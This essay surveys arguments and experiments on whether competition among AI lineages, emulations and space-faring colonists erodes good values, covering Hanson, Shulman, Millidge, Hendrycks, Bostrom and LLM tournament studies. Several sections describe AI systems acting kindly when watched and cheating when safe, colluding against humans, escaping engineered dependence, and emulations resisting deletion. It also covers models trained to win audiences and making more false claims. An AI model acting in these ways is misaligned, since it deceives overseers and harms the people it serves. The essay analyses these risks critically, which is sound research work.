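In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes each: (1) people who care most about the future will have outsized influence over it, (2) their values are not much worse than Christiano's, and (3) if both of these hold, the future will be good by his standards. Crawford calls people who care strongly about the future "longtermists" and those who also roughly share Christiano's values "aligned longtermists".

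He models the spread of values with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. If a group makes up a share *x* of the population and spreads at rate *f*, and the average rate is *f̄*, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average. If aligned longtermists start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at 1, they make up 60% after ten time steps. At a rate of 1.1, they take much longer. Crawford says they reach 5% within seven steps, but his equation gives between sixteen and seventeen if everyone else's rate is still 1.

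Then he adds fanatics, such as religious extremists and ethnic supremacists, who also have a long-term vision for the world. They start at 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The aligned longtermists now peak at just over 20%, when about half the population are fanatics, and then decline.

These rates are made up, as Crawford would agree, and he finds it implausible that any fanatical group would stay ahead permanently. He says fanaticism does well in times of fear and crisis, and gives the Crusades, Nazism and Maoism as examples. In another run of the model, several fanatical groups together start with 95% of the population and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the others drop to 0.8. Aligned longtermists start at 5%, spread at a steady 1.5 and eventually outnumber the fanatics, although some fanatical group is always spreading faster than they are. This seems closer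 to the historical cases than a permanent lead does, since the Nazi state, for example, lasted twelve years.

Crawford is right, though, that patience is not evidence of decency, since someone who wants to found a thousand-year empire is also patient. If selection favours only patience, it will not correct a bad mix of long-term values, so much of the outcome depends on the initial mix.

Crawford disputes the first premise by arguing that longtermists are more reluctant to take drastic action. They think more about the scale of what could go wrong, are less sure of the consequences, and doubt whether their present values would survive reflection. People with short-term aims can change the distant future without thinking about it, as Donald Trump did, in Crawford's example, by withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. But an impatient leader can have a large effect without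 gaining lasting control, and would prove Christiano's prediction wrong only by doing something irreversible, such as fixing the goals of a very powerful AI, before patient people had gained much influence.

Crawford challenges the third premise, pointing out that even aligned longtermists with sole control of advanced AI could fail to give it their values, or could give it values they would later reject. This matters because Christiano's argument relies on machines that can pass on values exactly.

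### The price of a faithful successor

Suppose a mind can pass on its values when it designs a more capable successor, but checking that the successor will want the same things takes time and resources. A lineage whose members accept any values in their successors, as long as those successors thrive, can skip the check and adopt a radical new design as soon as it works.

People already face a version of this choice. Some give to charity while they are young because they fear losing the wish to give. Some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith, and know less as a result. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, but some colonies became so powerful that they spread the parent country's influence much further than it would have spread otherwise.

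Let *v* be the share of its resources that a lineage spends on checking in each generation, and *d* the share of its successors that lose its values anyway. If an unchecked lineage without drift would multiply by *m*, the faithful part of this one multiplies by

*m*(1 − *v*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose checking successors' values slows a lineage's growth by 1% per generation but prevents all drift, while a lineage with the same values that doesn't check loses 3% of its successors to drift each generation. The lineage that checks grows faster. But a lineage that only wants its successors to want descendants can tolerate drift in their other values, so it might lose just 0.1% without checking. It then outgrows the lineage that checks by about 0.9% per generation, and competition keeps shifting values toward those of agents that want descendants, which Hanson expects to win in the end.

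Even agents that value having descendants must take some care in designing their successors, because a badly designed one might not value descendants. Some intermediate amount of checking should therefore do best, with the exact amount depending on the circumstances. If that amount lets values drift at all, new ones will keep appearing for selection to act on, and decoupling won't happen.

One reply is that an AI could keep its goals in a separate component and upgrade everything else around it. Current systems don't have that structure, and leaving a component labelled "goals" unchanged wouldn't guarantee that a cleverer system would act on it in the same way. Another reply is that developers can copy software exactly, but the hard part is redesigning a system, and an exact copy is no better than the original.

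A third, stronger reply is that a lineage needs to check a design only once, however many copies it then makes. Spread over a million copies, even a very thorough check adds almost no work per copy. That helps when a design stays in use for a long time. When better designs arrive in quick succession, a lineage that stops to check each one is always behind. So values should matter most to the outcome while invention is fast, and less as technology matures.

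An agent may expand because it wants to, or because it sees that expanding will help it get something else it wants. Competition therefore removes only the agents that neither value expansion nor have the patience to pursue it as a means to other goals. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, the agents couldn't plan around the payment rule, so selection acted directly on their prompts. If early AI lineages are similarly short-sighted, competition will gradually remove any concern for humans that puts them at a disadvantage. Later systems that plan consistently could protect whatever concern they still had.

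The amount depends on the number of generations in between, because even a 1% loss per generation adds up, as it did for lineage B.

### What copying does to loyalty

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010) describes a way to keep values fixed in emulations, which are software models that mimic a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. An employer could save one emulated worker and test it with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of its software until its loyalties were clear, then run as many copies as it liked. Experience might change a copy's values, so each copy would work for a limited time before the employer deleted it and started a fresh one from the saved state.

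The same method would raise output. People work much better when they are rested and interested, so the employer could save the worker's state at its best and start every short task from it. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times for jobs that take under an hour. An employer could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

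All of this requires copies that accept deletion. An emulation with an ordinary wish to survive would rather escape. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he expects such groups to dominate an unregulated market. Owners would keep making copies until wages barely covered the cost of the hardware. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let one lineage outbid the others for the computers they need to exist.

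Superorganisms would also be frightening opponents in a war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would completely destroy the enemy but also bring retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Individuals who care about their own lives would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies and would see them as little different from an ordinary day's deletions.

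Emulations can be copied exactly, as Christiano's argument requires, but competition among their lineages still selects strongly against one value, the wish to stay alive. Planning ahead doesn't protect this value, because an emulation can't accept deletion now in order to live later. An emulation that wants the world to contain music in a thousand years, by contrast, can work without music until then. Christiano did predict that wishes about oneself would disappear. How bad this is depends partly on what counts as survival. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere.

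Shulman thinks competition could still change values even if copying is reliable. With wages near subsistence, lineages would face great pressure to try software changes that raise output but might also alter their values or drive them insane. A lineage that refused could become too poor to keep running. The expense of checking successors is most dangerous under these conditions, because no lineage has resources to spare.

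### Burning the cosmic commons

The settlement of space is the case that writers have worked out in most detail. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists who travel between "oases" such as stars. A seed lands, builds a colony until it has resources *R*, and then launches more seeds. If the launcher costs *F* and each seed costs *C*, the colony can send out

*N* = (*R* − *F*)/*C*

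seeds. If one in *A* survives the journey, *G* = *N*/*A* of them arrive.

Hanson shows that *G* has to equal 1 at the front of the wave. If it were 2, some colonists could launch earlier or aim further, accept fewer survivors and overtake the leaders. Everything a colony produces beyond bare replacement therefore goes into speed. A colony might launch a trillion seeds so that one survives. Tougher seeds would be extremely valuable, because doubling their toughness would raise the chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million, and doubling it again would raise it to one in a thousand.

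Colonists at the frontier come to value whatever keeps them there. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations, at least if they keep their ancestors' preferences. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no sign of aliens, since such a wave of colonists could already have passed.

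The model assumes that colonists' values vary, that the race lasts long enough for selection to decide who leads it, and that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases. In the email discussion *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) defended the last assumption by pointing out that enforced rights could only slow colonisation, and that anyone who exceeded the permitted speed would become exponentially harder to catch as their lead grew.

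Wei Dai, who took part in the discussion, wondered whether the pressure would apply only at the borders of each region and leave the interior fairly untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Happiness as a delayed payload

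In 2012 Shulman offered a different reason for hope, one that doesn't need coordination. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start spreading through space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they can behave the same way until they reach the most distant galaxies accessible to them, and only then start building those homes.

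During the race, the Eudaimonians' seeds carry nothing extra except instructions for what to do afterwards. A seed already needs an enormous store of technical and astronomical data, so Shulman guesses that the instructions might enlarge it by one part in a billion. Because data is only a small part of a seed's mass, the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and variations in the distance between stars matter far more. If the Eudaimonians had instead devoted enough resources to happiness along the way to slow them by 1%, they would be 100 million light years behind.

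A lineage that gives up a fraction *c* of its resources in each of *n* generations ends up at about e^(−*cn*) of the size it would otherwise have reached. Crossing ten billion light years in hops of ten light years takes a billion generations. Over that many generations, giving up 1% each time leaves practically nothing, while giving up one part in a trillion leaves 99.9%. Hanson is therefore right if colonists stop to enjoy each star, but Shulman is right if they put off that enjoyment.

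Longer hops would help the colonists who don't wait, because they would need fewer generations. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses a proposal by Armstrong and Sandberg in which a single solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then sends copies of itself to every star there. A 1% loss at each of these two steps would leave colonists with about 98% of what they would otherwise have. But *Space races* notes that this kind of plan isn't designed for speed, so competition might push colonists towards a different strategy.

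Waiting works only if the race to settle space ends. In an infinite universe full of accessible resources, even the smallest difference in speed would eventually determine the outcome. In our universe, the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so there is a last galaxy to settle. But if colonists can then take star systems from one another, the Eudaimonians have to divide their resources between happiness and defence, which again puts them at a disadvantage in every generation. Shulman thinks the distances between stars would make conquest difficult. He adds that a civilisation worried about attack could use its resources quickly instead of making them last for trillions of years. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would be easier at that level of technology.

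The instructions also have to survive a billion rounds of copying. Shulman relies on error correction, which makes mutation far rarer in software than in animals. Hanson's assumption that technology has stopped changing helps Shulman's argument, since colonists who never redesign their seeds have no new designs to check. But selection doesn't preserve an instruction that has no effect until the race is over, so error correction alone has to preserve it. Cave fish lost their eyes after many generations in the dark, and a Eudaimonian seed whose instructions were corrupted would travel just as fast as the others.

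Waiting also doesn't save the resources that colonists burn during the race. Eudaimonians would burn stars for speed too, as long as doing so gained them more than it used up. Shulman expects them to stop well before the race ends, because extra speed is worth less as the unclaimed territory runs out.

### Costs that can't wait

Jim Buhler generalised Hanson's idea in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, part of his series *What values will control the Future?* (2023). The thesis is that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the most powerful civilisations will probably have expansionist values. He distinguishes competition within a civilisation from competition between civilisations, and expects internal competition to matter much more unless someone fixes the civilisation's values early on. He suspects that advanced AI would make internal competition faster and stronger.

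He calls the thesis trivially true but says he is unsure how much it matters, which seems the right attitude. If Shulman is correct, very different values lead to nearly the same expansion. One reader thought selection within a civilisation would be fairly weak, and observed that the people now trying to control advanced AI are more grasping than average, but not drastically so. Another pointed out that with good enough engines everyone would travel at close to the speed of light, so mild expansionists would spread about as fast as extreme ones.

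Buhler thinks that concern about suffering is especially vulnerable to competition, because an agent can put off creating happiness but has to avoid causing suffering at every stage. If the fastest probes run on software that suffers, an agent that refuses to build them will travel more slowly on every journey. It also has to take precautions against a terrible war with another civilisation before the two meet. A third reader compared technological progress to climbing a mountain. If many paths lead to the summit, refusing one of them makes little difference, but if the only path includes a step you won't take, someone else gets there first.

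This is a good objection to Shulman's optimism, but its strength depends on the kind of concern an agent has about suffering. An agent that wants to minimize total suffering might accept some in its probes to keep territory from rivals who would cause far more. The suffering on board would probably be small compared with what could happen after settlement, because probes are mostly fuel, shielding and machinery, with little room for computing. An agent that refuses to cause any suffering can't accept even that amount, so it is at a competitive disadvantage in every generation.

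Planning ahead therefore protects goals better than it protects rules. An agent can put off pursuing a goal for the distant future, but a rule against lying or killing applies every day, so suspending it until the competition is over means breaking it. Much of what people say about morality consists of such rules. Christiano expects patient agents to keep something close to our stated moral views, but where a rule puts its followers at a disadvantage, agents may keep only the part of those views that describes a good outcome. Some rules, such as keeping promises, could survive competition because they can also bring in partners and trade.

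## Whether competing AI systems become cooperative or selfish

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks that much of human morality survives competition because it benefits those who practise it, as keeping promises can. In a talk in December 2025 he argued that harsh competition produced kindness and fairness in humans, and might produce something similar among AI systems. Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to favour selfish systems that do not need people. Both could be right, because AI systems that treat each other well may still treat humans badly.

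### Why there are so many kinds of plankton

Millidge responds to Alexander's fear that minds able to copy themselves will compete away everything except the urge to multiply. He cites ocean plankton, which are enormously varied even though they live on the same sunlight, in water that offers few distinct places to live. He says one superior species should have replaced all the others if extreme competition worked as Alexander fears.

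He gives several reasons. An organism has limited energy, so a species that puts more into one ability has less for the rest, and each further increase helps less. A new species also creates opportunities for others to live on it or beside it. He emphasises frequency-dependent selection most, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. As a species spreads, others gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks.

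Suppose type A makes up a share *x* of a population and multiplies by 1.2 − 0.4*x* each generation, while type B always multiplies by 1. A grows almost 20% faster than B when it is rare and almost 20% slower when it is nearly universal. They grow at the same rate when *x* = ½, so the population settles at half A and half B. Something similar could happen with AI, since anyone who finds an attack that works on one copy of a popular model can use it on every copy.

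Frequency-dependent selection is a good answer to the fear that one design will replace everything. It is a weaker answer to the fear that what survives will be worthless, because it also protects cheats, which do best when they are rare and nearly everyone around them is honest.

### What anger is for

Millidge therefore needs a separate argument about values. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight alone, so he thinks competition favours traits that make cooperation work. Affection and friendship bring allies in hard times. Anger makes people punish cheats. Even envy helps, by turning people against anyone becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Many mammals have similar drives, so he doubts they are unique to humans.

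He treats duty, justice and liberalism as later inventions that let larger groups cooperate, and points out that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Language models learn about these ideas from human writing, so he expects AI systems to start with a good grasp of them. He also rejects Alexander's view that spare resources protect what people value. He thinks creatures that have them mostly drift into strange habits that do them no good, which is close to what Hanson fears for human culture.

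Millidge's account explains why competing creatures would punish cheats, but it doesn't show that they would feel angry. Mammals evolved anger, which drives them to do this. An AI might punish cheats because of a calculation, without feeling anything, and then Grace's worry about a world where nobody experiences anything would remain.

### How retaliation supports cooperation

The standard model here is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting always scores higher, since it gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

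Now suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another one, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates with such a partner can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ must be at least ½. If the chance of another round is 90%, cooperation earns 30 points and defection earns 14. If the chance is 25%, cooperation earns 4 and defection earns about 5.3. The end also has to be uncertain. If both agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

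This calculation doesn't require anyone to be kind, but some players must be willing to cooperate first. Suppose a share *x* of a population retaliates in this way and the rest always defect. Players are paired at random, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Two retaliators earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a retaliator meets a defector, the retaliator earns 9 and the defector 14. Retaliators therefore average 9 + 21*x* and defectors average 10 + 4*x*, so retaliators do better only if they make up more than about 6% of the population. If the chance of another round is 75%, they need to make up more than 20%.

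Here selection favours whichever type is already common, so the starting mix can decide the outcome. Millidge similarly thinks that if most early AI systems are well disposed towards people, they will have strong reasons to band together against the few that aren't.

### Millidge's conditions, and his doubts

Millidge lists six conditions under which cooperative values evolve, and isn't confident that AI systems will keep to them.

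| Condition | Why it matters | What may be different for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition must be able to resist its strongest member | Gaps in capability may become very large |
| Gains from trade | Agents with wholly opposed aims have nothing to offer each other | Agents that each care about one thing forever have less to trade than humans do |
| Means against defection | Much of morality exists to deter cheats | If AIs can read each other's minds, cheating may become impossible and that part of morality pointless |
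| Memory and reputation | Agents must know how others behaved before | AIs may remember far more than people, which should help |
| Communication | Agents need to negotiate | AIs may exchange internal states directly, and merge instead of negotiating |
| Limited computation | Agents that can't work out every case rely on rules such as "don't steal" | AIs may be able to calculate, each time, whether defecting pays |

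Several of these doubts are about AI systems meeting a condition for cooperation too well. Perfect monitoring and direct communication would make cooperation easier, but would also remove the problems that trust and loyalty evolved to solve.

Unequal power can remove the stronger agent's reason to cooperate. In the game above, an agent that defects gains 2 points immediately and then loses 2 in every later round, because its partner retaliates. If one agent is so strong that retaliation leaves it with 2 points a round instead of 1, it needs a 67% chance of another round before cooperation is the better choice. If retaliation leaves it with 2.9 points, it needs about 95%. If it gets 3 or more without its partner's help, it does at least as well as it would by cooperating, so no chance of another round is high enough. An AI that can already do everything without a person's help is in this position,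 because it loses nothing when the person refuses to work with it.

Millidge distinguishes between being stronger than any other agent and being stronger than all the others combined. Coalitions still matter in the range between the two, and he thinks that range is wide.

Merging is another way to remove the incentive to defect. Two agents that became one would choose the moves with the highest combined score. Both would cooperate, for a total of 6 points, compared with 5 when one defects and 2 when both do. They wouldn't need trust or punishment, because neither could gain at the other's expense. Millidge compares this to single cells joining to form animals. He thinks empires stopped growing largely because a pharaoh had to send generals who might want to be pharaoh themselves, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself.

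Millidge hopes that a merged mind would have decent values, since nobody would join one that cared only about paperclips. That is plausible while joining is voluntary and others are strong enough to refuse. But once the merged mind is stronger than everyone outside it, they have little to bargain with. The merged mind might also develop what Millidge calls mind cancer, in which some of its parts begin reproducing for their own sake, so selection would continue inside it.

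### Tournaments between language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments with these payoffs. Their main tournaments had 24 agents, two for each of twelve strategies. Ten strategies were simple programs, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. In the other two, a language model from Google or OpenAI chose each move, given a prompt with the rules, the chance that the match would end and the goal of scoring as many points as possible. Every agent played every other. Strategies then gained or lost copies according to the square of their score relative to the average, and the process repeated for five phases.

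When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, defection was in theory the better strategy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2% of its moves and grew from two agents to 16 of the 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and was extinct by the third phase. The remaining eight agents used a version of Tit for Tat that opens by defecting. A population like that earns close to 1 point per move, so even the winning agents scored less than the 3 points per move that mutual cooperation would have earned everyone.

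When the chance of ending was 10%, both models cooperated at least about 85% of the time. GPT-4o mini gained an agent, while Gemini stayed at two. A separate tournament included three language models, a simple program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and another that moves at random. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves.

These results fit the threshold of one half, though each tournament in the main design ran only once. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes another tournament, which repeated every pairing with 20 random seeds. It also warns that prompt instructions heavily influence how a model plays. So a high cooperation rate shows how a model plays under a particular prompt and may not reveal a fixed character.

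Short runs like these can show which behaviour scores well under given rules, but they are much less informative about long-run selection. When the chance of ending was 25%, the population with the newer models didn't change in five phases, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a balance between strategies. But their procedure rounds to whole agents. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third, so a steady 1% disadvantage like lineage B's would never have shown up.

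The tournaments also hold fixed most of what Millidge is unsure about. All agents are equally powerful, the payoffs never change, and no agent can merge with another or rewrite itself. The list of strategies is fixed too, so selection can act only on those the researchers supplied.

### What changes in a large group

Earlier evolutionary studies mostly studied agents interacting in pairs. According to *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), this was true of both *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) and a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, which put strategies from language models under selection in small populations. In a pair, an agent can retaliate against a partner that cheated it or rely on the partner's reputation, but both are harder in a large group.

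Willis and colleagues asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for group games and then turn each strategy into a short program. Half the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one. This produced 9,216 programs, which could play each other in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the models.

In one game, each player can keep a unit of money or put it into a fund that doubles it and shares the result equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. In a group of four, a player gets back half of what he contributes. In a group of 64, he gets back about 3%, so he gains nearly twice as much by keeping his money. Players see only how many others contributed, not who they were, so a player who stops contributing in protest hurts everyone in the group, including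 those who contributed.

In another game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows fully if everyone shows restraint. If they all do, each player earns 40 points over twenty rounds. If everyone takes as much as possible at the start, the resource never recovers and each player gets 4 points.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their AI assistant. Users compared results with random peers and tended to copy those who were doing better. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low. This could happen without any AI wanting to spread, because users only had to notice that somebody with a more selfish assistant was doing better. Willis and colleagues mention a real case with the same structure, in which programs collecting training data for language models put so much load on small code-hosting websites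 that some went down.

The simulation shows the outcome of imitation under these rules, but not how fast real users would reach it. It also leaves out contracts, fines and bans, which people commonly use to protect shared resources such as the lake in Alexander's example.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces may have more influence than developers' intentions on which AI systems spread, and that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Together, these claims suggest that the most influential AI systems will be selfish.

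He uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own heritable information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, which makes its ant host climb grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. He also counts an AI as selfish if it is generous to other AIs but not to humans. Millidge mostly offers evidence that AI systems cooperate with each other, which is compatible with this definition of selfishness.

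Hendrycks's main illustration is a company that tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, while a competitor tells its AI not to break the law. The first AI has every option the second has, plus some illegal ones, so he expects it to win. This is right when nobody can tell the two apart. But extra options can be a handicap if others know about them. For example, a customer who could inspect both systems would rather give access to his bank account to the one that can't steal.

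Hendrycks also expects competition to favour systems that merely seem useful, and systems that are hard to switch off because a business depends on them. He argues that the mechanisms that made humans and other animals cooperative wouldn't protect people from AI.

Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, he notes, because ravens can do little for us, and an AI far more capable than any human would likewise gain little from cooperating with us. In the repeated game, this corresponds to the stronger agent getting 3 points or more without its partner.

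### Helping relatives

Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread when

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the reproduction the helper gives up, *b* is the extra reproduction the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, so selection favours helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks reverses the inequality in his paper, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.

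The relatedness *r* between two exact copies of a model is close to 1 if most other systems belong to different lineages. Selection then favours almost any sacrifice by which the copies together gain more than they lose, as in Shulman's superorganisms. Between an AI and a human, *r* is about 0, so no benefit to the human is large enough for selection to favour a sacrifice by the AI. Kin selection would make AI systems loyal to their own lineage, which Hendrycks thinks would hurt people. He points out that we are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

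### Selection between groups

Selection can also favour behaviour that harms an individual but helps its group. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Each non-altruist leaves 1 + 2*s* copies of itself, where *s* is the share of altruists in its group, and each altruist leaves half a copy fewer. In the next generation, the altruists' share falls from 80% to 76% in the first group and from 20% to 14% in the second. But the first group grows much more, so the altruists' share of the whole population rises from 50% to 53%.

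If the groups never change their membership, selfish members eventually take over both. Altruists need some way to keep finding each other and excluding selfish members. A commenter on Hendrycks's paper thinks AI systems would be good at this because they may be able to check one another's code. In animals, two altruistic parents can also have a selfish child through mutation, whereas an AI that designs a successor has reason to make sure the successor shares its goals. Making sure of this depends on the same resource-intensive checking of successors that could prevent decoupling.

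Hendrycks accepts that selection between groups could make AIs good to each other. But he argues that a group made up only of AIs would outcompete a group that also included humans once the humans used more resources than they contributed. He adds that groups whose members are kind to each other can be vicious to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop but attack other troops mercilessly.

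### Who counts as a partner

Cooperation among some agents can harm others. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by both refusing to confess, which weakens the prosecutor's case. Companies that fix prices cooperate at their customers' expense. The experiments with language models measure only the players' scores, so even constant cooperation would not show how the models treat those outside the game.

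AIs may share a lineage and communicate much faster with each other than with people. These features make cooperation among AIs likely, but could also lead them to exclude humans. Millidge recognises this problem and would like to link human brains directly to AI systems so that people can take part, though he presents this as speculation. A faster link wouldn't by itself give humans anything that AIs need.

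Moral reasoning might persuade AI systems to include humans in their cooperation even if the systems gained nothing by it. Hendrycks replies that this would happen only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them act on them. Someone who gave each condition an 80% chance, and thought them independent, would give all three together a 51% chance. The second might fail if, for example, an AI accepted utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, and concluded that humans use too much space and energy.

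### Motives and fitness

The same commenter objects that Hendrycks conflates two meanings of altruism. In the evolutionary sense, behaviour is altruistic if it lowers the agent's fitness and raises someone else's. In the everyday sense, behaviour is altruistic if the agent cares about the other for the other's sake. A parent who loves a child is altruistic in the everyday sense, but caring for the child usually raises the parent's fitness. A babysitter who works only for money, and has fewer children because of the long hours, is altruistic only in the evolutionary sense.

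Selection against evolutionary altruism is compatible with genuine concern for others. If people prefer to copy AIs that care about them, caring raises an AI's fitness. Hendrycks says he is describing behaviour, not motives, but his conclusion about AIs with no reason to care for humans requires a link between the two. The commenter is right that natural selection alone doesn't establish that link.

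One objection is that people can only copy AIs that seem to care, and a selfish AI might act kindly when watched and cheat when it is safe. The commenter hopes that developers can remove selfish systems before they are able to pretend. Hendrycks is less hopeful, arguing that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people learned to behave well when they were likely to be punished for misbehaving.

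### Models trained to win an audience

How much competition rewards appearances depends on what customers can check. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

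The trained models then competed against their untrained originals on new items. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. The results are from the training that included the audience's thoughts.

| Model and task | Contests won by the trained model | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
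| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model said a watch case was silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure is correct for Qwen, whose rate rose from about 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. For Llama, disinformation fell by 29%, even though its posts became more popular. So competition for an audience doesn't always increase false claims, and the size of the effect varies a lot.

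The audience judged each pair of messages once and never found out whether the claims were true. Real customers can return a watch case that isn't silicone and avoid the seller next time. So the experiment leaves out memory and reputation, two of the things Millidge expects to keep competitors honest. El and Zou also showed some of the sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this tested only whether the pitches were persuasive.

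This was also training within a model, not selection among lineages, but it shows what this kind of audience rewards. If developers whose models please such an audience earn more and deploy more copies, selection would push the population in the same direction.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes changing what competition rewards and limiting what AI systems can do. Developers could train a system to follow a simulated parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate part of the system that blocks harmful actions, and use other AI systems to inspect the system's internal workings for signs of deception. He doesn't think honesty alone would be enough, since an honest system might still believe that a dangerous plan was safe.

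He also wants governments to regulate AI and cooperate to reduce competitive pressure, and advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades or building any that can suffer. Boudry and Friederich think he overstates the danger, since people still direct AI's evolution.

Hendrycks's "AI Leviathan" is the proposal closest to Millidge's thinking. It is a coalition of AIs and humans that would stop any single AI from seizing power, and he models it on the way human groups band together against a would-be tyrant. Like Millidge's coalitions, it works only as long as no member is stronger than all the others combined.

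Cooperation also has to include humans. Hendrycks acknowledges that AIs might collude against people, and suggests designing them so that they can't multiply or work properly without us. He mentions corals, which give the algae living inside them shelter and compounds they need for photosynthesis, and in return get up to 90% of the organic material the algae make. Humans would have to engineer a similar dependence into AI, and any lineage that found a way around it would keep the resources it had been using to support us. Hendrycks therefore expects the dependence to help only for a while.

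## The case for bringing evolution under control

Hendrycks's engineered dependence would stop protecting people once one lineage escaped it, and so would any safeguard that binds only some competitors. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that if competition tends to eliminate the kinds of life people value, only a power that sets the terms for everyone can prevent this. But he also says there is "no strong reason either for or against" assuming that competition has this tendency.

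### Why past progress guarantees nothing

Evolution on Earth has gone from simple replicators to creatures with language and science, and people have become healthier and richer over the last few centuries. Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view", after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, for the belief that progress will continue because it has so far. He points out that observers can only arise where evolution has gone well, the same problem that weakened Hanson's historical evidence.

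But he rests his case on the simpler point that evolution may favour different traits under different conditions. Even if it was almost certain to produce conscious, playful minds, it did so among animals that reproduce slowly and can't take their own brains apart. People's present wants aren't a settled result of selection either. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly any men do.

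### Minds that hire out their thinking

One of Bostrom's two scenarios starts with uploads, which Shulman calls emulations. Engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic and buys time on a specialist module whenever it needs its accounts done. Then it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. An upload that insisted on doing all its own thinking would produce less than its rivals, which would gradually outcompete it.

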